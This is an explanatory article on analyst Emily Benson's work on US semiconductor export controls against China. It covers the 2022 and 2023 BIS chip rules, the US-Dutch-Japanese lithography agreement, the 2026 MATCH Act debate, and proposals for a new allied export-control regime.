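# Emily Benson on semiconductor export controls and allied coordination against China

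## Emily Benson's career and her reading of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules

Emily Benson is an American analyst of trade and technology policy. Much of her published work concerns semiconductors and the US rules intended to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The US can write these rules alone, but their effectiveness depends on Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and a few other places whose companies could sell China what American companies may not. Benson often writes about this dependence.

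### Career

Benson came to chip policy through law and transatlantic politics. She studied international affairs and political science at the University of Colorado and took a master's degree in political science in Geneva. As a graduate student, she spent a summer in the trade section of the European Union's delegation to the United States. The Hinrich Foundation's *Emily Benson*, a profile from her think-tank years, also records that she spent several years working on sanctions and export controls at an international law firm, and that she worked against the trade in art smuggled out of conflict zones. She handled transatlantic legislative affairs at a European foundation, which BST Europe's *Emily Benson* identifies as the Bertelsmann Foundation.

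In 2021 she joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In May 2023 CSIS announced her appointment as director of its new Project on Trade and Technology (CSIS 2023). She later served as a senior adviser at the US Department of Commerce, in a unit that dealt with geopolitical risk in critical supply chains. According to KEI's *Emily Benson*, she is now head of strategy at Minerva Technology Futures and has a non-resident post at CSIS.

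CEPA's *Kevin Allison*, a profile of Minerva's founder, describes the company as a geopolitical intelligence and policy advisory firm specialising in AI. Benson advises its clients on risks to their trade and investment decisions in advanced technologies, so the policies she comments on in public affect the companies that pay her firm. She wrote about the chip rules in 2023, before she took that job, and has given her more recent interviews since.

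### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software, technology or services abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Many of these rules concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items.

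An exporter that needs a licence can still sell if BIS approves its application. The outcome depends largely on whether BIS starts from a presumption of approval, judges case by case, or starts from a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. BIS can attach the requirement to a destination, a use (such as building a supercomputer) or a particular buyer. It lists such buyers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled items without a licence.

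Benson and Catharine Mouradian, a research assistant at CSIS, wrote an essay for Allen and colleagues' *The Post-October 7 World* (2023), a CSIS collection of national perspectives on the chip rules. They give most weight to the problem of backfilling, in which one producing country stops selling an item and the buyer switches to a supplier in a country that still sells it. The country that imposed the control loses revenue, and its adversary gets the goods anyway.

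### The October 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the controls that made this problem urgent. It justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. BIS added that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, had made it harder to tell a harmless customer from a military one.

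The October 7 controls drew two separate lines, which are easy to run together. One concerned the chips China could buy, and BIS defined it by the performance of the finished chip. The other concerned the chips China could make, and BIS defined that by manufacturing technology. Benson and Mouradian give the manufacturing thresholds:

| Kind of chip | What it does | Where the control begins |
|---|---|---|
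| Logic | Carries out calculations | 16-nanometre process or lower |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | 18-nanometre process or lower |
| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing process, and a lower figure generally means a more advanced one. Many chipmaking tools can make both older and more advanced chips, so for these tools BIS based its rules on what the factory produced. A Chinese plant making only older chips could still receive them, but one making more advanced chips faced a presumption of denial. BIS kept case-by-case review for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

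BIS also restricted what "US persons" could do. Earlier law stopped them from helping foreign weapons programmes mainly when they knew they were doing so. The new rule required a licence for supporting advanced chip production in China even if the engineer or company could not determine what the chips were for. Benson and Mouradian point out that the restriction reached some employees in China who were not US citizens. They also write that the October 7 controls included "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. This is too broad, because BIS expressly excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirement for advanced chips and the computers containing them.

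Under a foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over items made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The October 7 controls created two such rules, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and widened an older one covering 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Benson and Mouradian suggest that Washington could have used this authority on ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking tools, if the Dutch government had not tightened its own licensing. Francesca Ghiretti and Antonia Hmaidi, writing on the European Union in the same collection, note that the United States had not originally applied such a rule to chipmaking tools. The official text supports them, since both new rules concern computing. The threat of a further rule for ASML's machines was real, but Washington had not written one in October 2022.

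To explain the purpose of the rules, Benson and Mouradian start with a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country should seek "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. They write that observers saw this as a shift from delaying foreign military capabilities to degrading them. The older practice accepted that an adversary would eventually get a technology and tried to make it wait. They also cite William Reinsch, a former head of BIS, who surmised that the bureau had quietly given up looking for "reliable" customers in China, which would bring its policy closer to how Washington treated the Soviet bloc.

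"Degrading" may be too strong. Wonho Yeon, the collection's South Korean contributor, read the same measures as letting China keep the level it had reached but not advance, which is closer to a freeze. BIS wrote of limiting China's access for uses contrary to US interests. The best evidence for "degrading" is that the limits on US persons covered servicing as well as sales, because a factory that loses its maintenance engineers can lose output it already had.

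Benson and Mouradian write sympathetically about the controls, but they also report the losses that American toolmakers expected. Lam Research warned of losing up to $2.5 billion in 2023, and its competitor KLA expected to lose between $600 million and $900 million. Such companies fund future research partly from export income. The essay's market figures also suggest that the controls on chips were always more secure than those on chipmaking tools. American companies design nearly all high-end processors, so few foreign competitors could undercut a US rule on selling them. In chipmaking tools, the American share is 41.7 percent. CSIS counted 11 advanced kinds of US tool with no foreign substitute, but the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, come from the Netherlands and Japan.

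### The October 2023 update

A year later BIS revised the controls, and Benson reviewed the changes in a CSIS commentary, *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). The most technical change concerned the chips China could buy, and Nvidia's actions were a major reason for it.

A chip met the 2022 threshold only if it both calculated fast enough and exchanged data with other chips fast enough. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes per second, counted in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to volatile memory. Training a large AI model takes many chips working together, so the speed of the links between them matters. A designer can also lower that speed without changing the rest of the chip. Nvidia did this with its A100 and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was the equivalent version of its newer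 H100. Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) describes the A800 and H800 as just under the American limit, and the A800 as a top seller in China.

BIS responded by dropping the link speed altogether. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it explained that some chips below the old line offered nearly the same capacity for training AI models as those above it. The new test rests on a figure called total processing performance:

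*Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An exporter adds up the results for every processing unit on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest total. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold.

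Nvidia's published rating for the H800 is roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, excluding the sparse-data shortcuts that exporters must ignore under the rule. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives about 15,800, more than three times the processing threshold. The H800 was legal in 2022 only because its links were slow, so it fell under the control once link speed stopped counting.

With only that test, a Chinese buyer could have ordered a larger number of weaker chips. So BIS added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors). For a data-centre chip bound for China the thresholds work like this:

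| Total processing performance | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS instead |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS instead |

A hypothetical chip that scores 2,400 on 400 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6. That is above the 5.92 threshold, so the chip needs a licence even though its score is half the main threshold of 4,800. If the same performance were spread over 800 square millimetres, the density would be 3, and the exporter could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the sale may go ahead. A chip of about 811 square millimetres that scores exactly 4,800 has a density of 5.92, so in effect BIS applied the standard it had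 set for a very large chip to smaller ones.

Benson correctly explained the switch from link speed to density, and she expected it to cover far more chips but affect few companies. Her account of the lower tier is less exact. She described a "gray zone" of chips outside the technical threshold, aimed largely at products like the A800 and H800, but by the arithmetic above, the H800 belongs in the top tier. She also wrote that most chips for phones and cars would have a presumption of approval. Under the rule, chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are not subject to this control if they score below 4,800, and the presumption of approval depends on the chip's destination.

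The other large change was to extend the licence requirement for chips to more destinations, because BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. By Benson's count, the update added 43 countries, in groups that the United States associates with national security risks, missile technology or an arms embargo. One was Kyrgyzstan, where she noted an odd rise in chip trade for a country that had previously traded few chips. But BIS would generally approve sales to countries not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries therefore faced the same presumption of denial as buyers in China.

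The expansion for chipmaking tools was smaller, covering 22 countries, all under US arms embargoes. BIS added several dozen kinds of equipment to the controls, including machines for etching and for depositing thin layers of material, partly to match new Dutch and Japanese licensing rules. It also clarified the limits on US persons and made exceptions for some who worked in allied countries.

Finally, BIS added 13 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, which hire foundries (contract manufacturers) to make their chips. Benson pointed out that foundries outside China and the United States would now need an American licence to ship chips to the listed companies. Without that requirement, a Chinese designer cut off from Nvidia's products could have had its own chips made abroad.

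### Her verdict and the gaps

Benson concluded that the purpose of the controls had not changed since 2022 but the means had grown. Sullivan often spoke of a "small yard" of sensitive technologies behind a "high fence". Benson saw "a far taller fence around a yard that is expanding, however incrementally". The evidence for her reading is good, since BIS gave the same military reasons in both years while the lists of chips, tools, countries and companies all became longer. She left open whether the controls would make the United States and its allies safer.

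She was more definite about what the update had missed. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent time on one through a cloud service whose hardware was legally located in another country. Controls on shipping goods do not easily cover such rentals because nothing is shipped. She and Mouradian had raised this in September 2023, but the October rules left the gap open, and BIS asked for public comment. Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel cite iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company that had already used the gap to rent access to Nvidia's A100.

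Benson and Mouradian compared the wider problem to whack-a-mole and wanted rules that BIS could revise often. But frequent revisions can burden companies, which had already told BIS that the 2022 text was so complex that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but still simplified the chip test, and Benson reported that it planned to revise the rules every year. Officials also have to apply each revision. Benson had called for stronger enforcement in 2023, and in Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025) she put the bureau's staff at 218 people for around 30,000 licence applications.

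### US chip sales to China in late 2026

Washington has since partly loosened the chip controls. Under measures from January 2026, exporters may send certain advanced chips to China if the chips first enter the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff, among other conditions, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026). AgentScout's *US-China Chip Export Controls* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as open to case-by-case review. The H200 is more capable than the H800, which BIS barred in 2023. Enforcement remains in dispute. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (July 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused BIS of leaving a loophole through which companies like Huawei could obtain advanced AI chips.

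## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls on chipmaking tools

Washington can change its rules on AI chips more or less alone, but not those on chipmaking tools. When BIS cut off tool sales to advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell there. In late January 2023 the Biden administration reached an agreement with both governments to close that gap, but none of the three published the terms.

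Benson and Gregory Allen, who directed CSIS's work on AI governance, tried to reconstruct the agreement in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which CSIS published that March. Some officials had told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open.

### Why the United States needed both countries

One danger was backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese companies would replace American sales to China. American companies dominate several kinds of tool, including those for etching and for depositing thin films. Dutch and Japanese competitors had mostly stayed out of these markets because they might have spent billions on research to win only a small, unprofitable share. After the October 7 controls, a Japanese toolmaker with the Chinese market to itself might find the research worth paying for, and could later use the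 new machines to take customers from American companies elsewhere. Allen and Benson estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They don't explain how they reached either figure, so the comparison is best treated as rough.

The other danger was lithography, where Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main machines in 2019. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Washington therefore wanted the allies to promise not to replace the American tools and to stop selling China their own best lithography machines.

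### How Allen and Benson inferred the terms

They used public evidence about what Dutch and Japanese companies sold, how BIS had designed its own rules, and what Dutch and EU law allowed. They assumed that Washington had asked its allies for rules with the same goals as the American ones. Because unnamed sources had confirmed to CSIS that the deal covered both advanced lithography and backfilling, they only had to infer which lithography tools it would restrict and how the Dutch government would impose the restrictions.

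The American rules suggested an answer to the first question. They still allowed tools that serve both older and newer chips to go to the 28-nanometre plants of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but in practice not to its 14-nanometre plants. This raised the question of which lithography machines a factory needs to reach the 16-nanometre threshold.

Lithography machines come in five generations. EUV was the easy case, since the Dutch government had granted no licences to sell EUV scanners to China since 2019. I-line machines, already common in the mid-1980s, are no use for advanced chips. The three generations in between are all DUV machines: krypton fluoride (KrF), argon fluoride (ArF) dry and ArF immersion. KrF and ArF are the gases that produce the light. Immersion machines use the same light as ArF dry ones but put water between the lens and the silicon, which allows finer patterns.

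Allen and Benson expected the controls to cover immersion machines but let China keep buying KrF and ArF dry machines. China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was already marketing both of those types, though its best were prototypes, and controls achieve less when the buyer has a domestic substitute. In 2021, a US national commission on AI and a Georgetown University research centre had singled out EUV and immersion machines. Narrower controls would also be easier for the rest of Europe to accept.

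### Why immersion machines escaped the existing limit

The Netherlands and Japan already controlled some lithography machines under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states decide by consensus which arms and dual-use items to control. Its list covers a machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or one that can print a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nanometres or less. Allen and Benson report that only EUV machines met either test, and the arithmetic bears them out. The control list gives this formula:

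*Minimum resolvable feature size = wavelength × K factor ÷ numerical aperture*

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The K factor stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the light-sensitive coating and the angle of the light, and the Wassenaar list fixes it at 0.35. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of up to 1.35, which gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, just outside the limit. The machine also falls outside the other test, which covers only wavelengths shorter than 193 nanometres.

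| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Typical best aperture | Result at K = 0.35 | Result at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KrF | 248 | 0.93 | 93 nm | 67 nm |
| ArF dry | 193 | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| ArF immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the constant, called the K factor. At 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure, the 45-nanometre limit falls between immersion and dry machines, where Allen and Benson expected the new line. The Dutch and American rules that followed in 2023 both kept the 45-nanometre figure and lowered the constant to 0.25.

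The formula also doesn't account for multiple patterning, in which a factory splits a dense pattern into several exposures to print finer features than the machine could in one pass. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that even some KrF machines could print features smaller than 45 nanometres this way. Allen and Benson replied that a factory using only older equipment would find it extremely hard to make advanced chips in competitive quantity, quality and price. Their doubt about quantity has not held up for immersion machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines and expects them to be capable of printing millions of high-end logic dies this year for Huawei's AI chips. Price may matter less than Allen and Benson assumed if Beijing is willing to subsidise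 production.

### The bet on Article 4

Any Dutch control on immersion machines needed a legal basis outside Wassenaar, because Russia could veto changes to the Wassenaar list. An EU-wide ban needed the agreement of every member state. ASML thought the Dutch parliament would have to pass a new law, which was awkward for a governing coalition with a thin majority.

Allen and Benson saw another way for the Netherlands to impose controls in Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation. It lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for use in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. BIS had justified its own rules partly by citing China's use of supercomputers in nuclear weapons research. They think this justification was true but was also meant to remind the Dutch government that it could invoke Article 4. They offer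 no direct evidence that BIS intended this.

The Dutch government instead used Article 9, which lets a member state restrict unlisted dual-use items on grounds of public security or human rights. Article 9 suited the task better because it allowed officials to write a general list. Article 4 depends on the suspected use of a particular item, so they would have had to connect a lithography machine to a chip, the chip to a supercomputer and the supercomputer to a warhead. Allen and Benson were still right on the most politically important point, that parliament would not have to pass a new law. The trade minister issued the list as a ministerial regulation.

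### What the two governments did

Japan moved first, requiring licences from July 2023 for 23 more kinds of tool. Eleven were for depositing films, four were for lithography, and the rest were for etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. The trade ministry did this by amending an ordinance under existing law. The breadth of the list fits the no-backfilling promise that Allen and Benson described, and their guess that the deal reached well beyond lithography.

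The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September 2023. It required licences for immersion machines, as they had predicted, but at first only for those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one printed layer with the layer beneath, and it matters a great deal in multiple patterning, where several exposures have to fit together. The requirement applied to ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

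The United States went further in October 2023, when BIS extended its control to machines with overlays of up to 2.40 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. It also claimed authority over Dutch-made machines with any controlled American content. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the 1970i and 1980i under its own licensing, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. In April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment. The controls therefore ended up about where Allen and Benson had put the line, but eighteen months late and after American pressure.

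Allen and Benson were less accurate about how the allies would treat license applications. They expected both countries to distinguish between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories in China, as BIS did, but neither country's published list does so. In written answers, the Dutch government describes its controls as neutral between countries and says that officials judge each application on its merits. Practice may be stricter than the published policy, however. Allen and Benson had warned that the Dutch government might never announce a presumption of denial, and case-by-case licensing can amount to a ban, as it has for EUV machines.

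The allies also did not match every American restriction. For example, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) that neither country barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories. She still counts the agreement as a political success, because three governments imposed joint controls in peacetime without going through the established regimes. She credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and the goodwill from coordinating sanctions on Russia.

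### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the remaining gaps. According to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, the bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, which the Netherlands only partly restricts, and further limit the servicing of machines already there.

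The bill has changed since then, and Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a narrower draft that still included the countrywide limit on immersion machines. The mechanism is easiest to follow in Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in June for the House defence bill. The process would run as follows:

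1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify the "chokepoint" tools that China cannot make for itself in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. Meanwhile they ask allied governments to restrict those tools throughout China, refuse sales to the listed factories and require licences for servicing there.
3. After 240 days they certify that every ally has complied, or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
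4. If any ally has not complied, the United States imposes the controls itself on goods from that country.

The last step would depend partly on American parts. Baumgartner's text directs agencies to consider controls on components such as DUV light sources, which an ASML subsidiary makes in California. It also asserts US authority over foreign tools with any controlled American content. US agencies could lift the controls once the ally adopted its own.

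The MATCH Act's countrywide controls exempt existing factories in China that belong to companies from outside China and the other listed adversaries. The whole section would also expire after five years. At least for this version, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* therefore overstates the case when it suggests that the act would make US policy almost immutable.

### Benson and Linafelter's case against it

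Benson and Lexi Linafelter, a research assistant at CSIS, set out their objections in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* in spring 2026. They agree with the sponsors that controls by one country have limits, but they oppose turning quiet cooperation into an American legal mandate.

The first issue is sovereignty. Benson and Linafelter argue that the two governments had restricted their toolmakers discreetly, partly to limit Chinese retaliation, and that a public order from Washington would make this discretion impossible. American tariffs and threats against a NATO ally had also made cooperation harder to defend at home. The Dutch reaction has supported their argument. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma,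 objected in Washington to "cooperation by force".

They also cite ASML's revenue, 27 percent of which came from China in 2025, against roughly 16 percent from the United States. Stanciuc puts China's share at nearly a third. The figures may differ because one counts only machines and the other includes servicing. Both overstate what the bill would cost ASML, which could still sell dry DUV machines and supply the exempt foreign-owned factories. Even so, ASML's revenue from China explains why no Dutch government would accept the bill lightly.

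Benson and Linafelter's legal argument is their weakest. They write that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can unilaterally restrict an item that the Wassenaar list does not already cover. But in 2023 both governments controlled immersion lithography machines that fell outside the Wassenaar limit. Benson and Allen had already argued that the Dutch deal must have gone beyond Wassenaar. A broader legal survey, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, also found that US allies can generally introduce some controls on chips and chipmaking equipment outside the multilateral regimes, and that enforcement capacity and willingness matter.

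A narrower version of the claim would be easier to defend. Besides controls on a list of machines, the bill calls for a presumption of denial for one country, which conflicts with the stated Dutch policy of neutrality, and for licences for servicing. EU law generally requires licences for technical assistance only for the weapons-related and military uses named in Article 4, so a general control on maintenance visits might well need new legislation. Benson and Linafelter are also right that the EU has no equivalent of BIS to enforce such rules, which leaves a single member state exposed if China retaliates.

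The argument about negotiating capacity has received less attention but may be the strongest. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, reduced staff contact with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated the earlier deals. Kilcrease credits much the same resources for the success of 2023. Under Baumgartner's text, the State Department and a depleted BIS would have 240 days to agree with several governments at once on tools, factories, licensing and servicing. If they ran out of time, the American controls would take effect automatically, even where an ally had been willing to negotiate.

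### The sponsors' argument

Supporters of the bill start from the whack-a-mole problem that Benson and Mouradian described in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* uses the same image to argue for countrywide controls, since Chinese buyers can use fronts and corporate restructuring to evade rules that name specific companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, also complains that it is unfair for American toolmakers to face stricter rules than their allied competitors and lose sales to them (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

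They also have an answer to the charge of coercion. Restrictions work only if countries act together, and none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market (CNAS, 2026). A deadline with a penalty could break that deadlock. The record gives this some support. The Netherlands extended its licensing to the 1970i and 1980i only after Washington had claimed authority over the same machines, which is roughly the sequence the bill would make automatic.

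But that episode involved two older models and a government still on good terms with Washington. The administration had also let allies decide on their own controls. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* notes that when BIS widened its claims over foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries able to impose such controls themselves. The MATCH Act would replace that discretion with a deadline. The sponsors are more persuasive about the size of the gap, especially if AEI is right about China's DUV fleet, but Benson and Linafelter are more persuasive about whether this administration could negotiate a solution in eight months.

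### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Its supporters then attached it to the Senate's version of the defence policy bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In August, three conservative groups urged House leaders to pass the MATCH Act and two related chip bills (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

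As of early December, the MATCH Act is not law. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a Dutch news agency report of 2 December, a vote is expected in the middle of the month, and the measure has almost no chance of defeat while it stays attached to the defence bill. That day, at a press appearance in Paris with the French president, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposal extraordinarily unwise. The Dutch parliament has warned American lawmakers in a letter that they risk undermining the technological lead they want to protect. On 4 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

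## Building a lasting export control arrangement among allies

The 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan covered only chipmaking tools, so the United States would have to negotiate again for the next sensitive technology. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that Congress has long pressed for broader coordination to prevent backfilling. The Wassenaar Arrangement already coordinates controls on dual-use items, but Benson has argued in several CSIS pieces that allies need something beyond it.

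### The limits of Wassenaar

In CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, Benson and Margot Putnam, then an intern there, explain the problem, starting with Russia's veto over changes to the control list. They write that Russia became more obstructive after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to it. Their evidence is indirect because the proceedings are confidential. They also find it unclear why Russia did not block a modest 2021 change that added chip design software, though the simplest explanation may be that the change came before the invasion.

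In January 2024, Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, said at a CSIS event that Russia was "basically blocking decisions" at Wassenaar. The arrangement was already slow. Members hold one plenary meeting a year, and adding a technology to the control list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. By comparison, BIS took only one year to replace the chip threshold that Nvidia had designed around.

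Putnam and Benson's second criticism is that governments built Wassenaar for "the hardware age". Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but not an algorithm sent over the internet. The lists cover software mainly where it relates to controlled hardware or to a dangerous use. They also cover some other software, such as tools for breaking into computer networks, but when Putnam and Benson wrote, they did not cover AI systems that find security vulnerabilities. Open-source AI is even harder to control because the information is already public. This criticism matters more for AI models than for chips and chipmaking tools, for which the veto is the more serious obstacle.

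The third limit is that Wassenaar does not target any country. Members agree on what to control, but each decides under its own law whether to allow a particular sale. The Netherlands can therefore refuse to license a listed machine for China, but the United States cannot use Wassenaar to stop a sale that the Dutch government approves.

Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), had a clear target, and CSIS's *Wa Wa Wassenaar* credits it with forging an allied consensus on exports to the Soviet Union and its satellites. CoCom members could also block one another's exports, a power that Wassenaar's founders left out.

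The effect was visible in the 1990s, when China launched Project 909 to develop its own chips. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive chipmaking tools before American regulators had finished discussing their own companies' licence applications. Sujai Shivakumar and two CSIS colleagues recount the episode in *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. They also note that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have significant chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar.

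One possible remedy was "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would expel Russia or carry on without it. Dombrovskis suggested that the EU could uniformly apply the decisions Russia had blocked across its member states. In CSIS's *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), Benson was doubtful about expulsion because she saw little legal precedent for removing a country from an international institution and thought it could antagonise members that wanted to stay non-aligned. Leaving Wassenaar would be harder still, because many countries base their export control laws on its lists.

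The European version has done better than she might have expected. In 2025 the European Commission added quantum and chipmaking items to the EU's common control list, including some that Wassenaar's members had been unable to adopt by consensus. This got around the veto without expelling anyone. But it did not create a common policy on China, because the list names no target country and member states still decide on licences.

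### The coalition against Russia

Governments had already acted together outside Wassenaar in 2022. According to the German research institute SWP, the United States and 37 other countries imposed export controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, without any formal arrangement. Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission on China that the controls covered the whole Russian economy. They were meant to let purely commercial goods through while stopping even fairly basic technology with possible military uses, and officials would deny licences for the restricted items.

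The immediate effect was a 75 percent fall in Russia's imports of computers, telecommunications equipment and microelectronics between December 2021 and April 2022, according to a study of exports from 34 countries by the think tank Bruegel. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* cites this figure but warns that official trade data rarely include smuggling. The report says a military buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to expose it. BIS analysts were looking for such companies mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, because their trade databases crashed routinely. The report argues that better software could automatically show an analyst, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military.

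The same report cites wreckage from Ukraine as evidence that earlier controls had failed. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons systems, at least 80 of them subject to US controls. Some parts in a Kalibr cruise missile dated from 2018 and 2019, after Russia's seizure of Crimea had led to tighter restrictions. These finds are weak evidence about the 2022 coalition, because Russia probably bought most of the parts before 2014, when the rules were looser.

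Ribakova (2024) provides better evidence on the coalition, telling a Senate committee that supply chains had adapted. Many components, a significant share of them from producers in coalition countries, were reaching Russia through intermediaries in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The coalition had therefore got the main producers to adopt similar rules, but had not solved how to enforce them outside the group.

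Benson was cautious early on about using this coalition as a model for China. She and William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Assessing Progress within the TTC* (May 2022) that it was unclear whether Europe would cooperate as closely if Washington sought tougher limits on technology transfer to China. Their caution proved justified five months later, when the United States issued the October 7 controls without a commitment from its allies to join. A war in Europe had given the coalition a shared view of the threat, but the allies had no comparable agreement about China.

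Benson later made this point about export controls in general. In a report with Catharine Mouradian and Andrea Leonard Palazzi, she argued that the older regimes succeeded because their members agreed on what threatened national security, according to the Hinrich Foundation's summary, *Toward a US Economic Security Strategy*. CSIS's *Project on Trade and Technology* lists the report as published in July 2024.

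### The Economic and Technology Security Regime

Benson makes her most ambitious proposal with Mouradian in *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. They evaluate five main options and concede that all have serious drawbacks and none is clearly the best. They still conclude that allies need a new institution, which they call the Economic and Technology Security Regime (ETSR), because of rising geopolitical risk, the reorganisation of supply chains and the spread of new technologies.

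The ETSR would cover much more than Wassenaar does. Its members would coordinate export controls, other trade tools, and investment screening, in which governments review investments for security risks. They would also work together on supply chain problems and industrial strategy, including subsidies for domestic chip plants.

A government that restricts its own toolmakers bears an immediate cost, while all the allies share the security benefit. If the same institution also handled subsidies and supply chains, its members could offer that government something in return, such as a share of new chip investment or help when China cuts off a material. Benson's 2024 commentary adds another reason to combine these subjects: the United States and the EU were struggling to keep their chip subsidies from working against each other.

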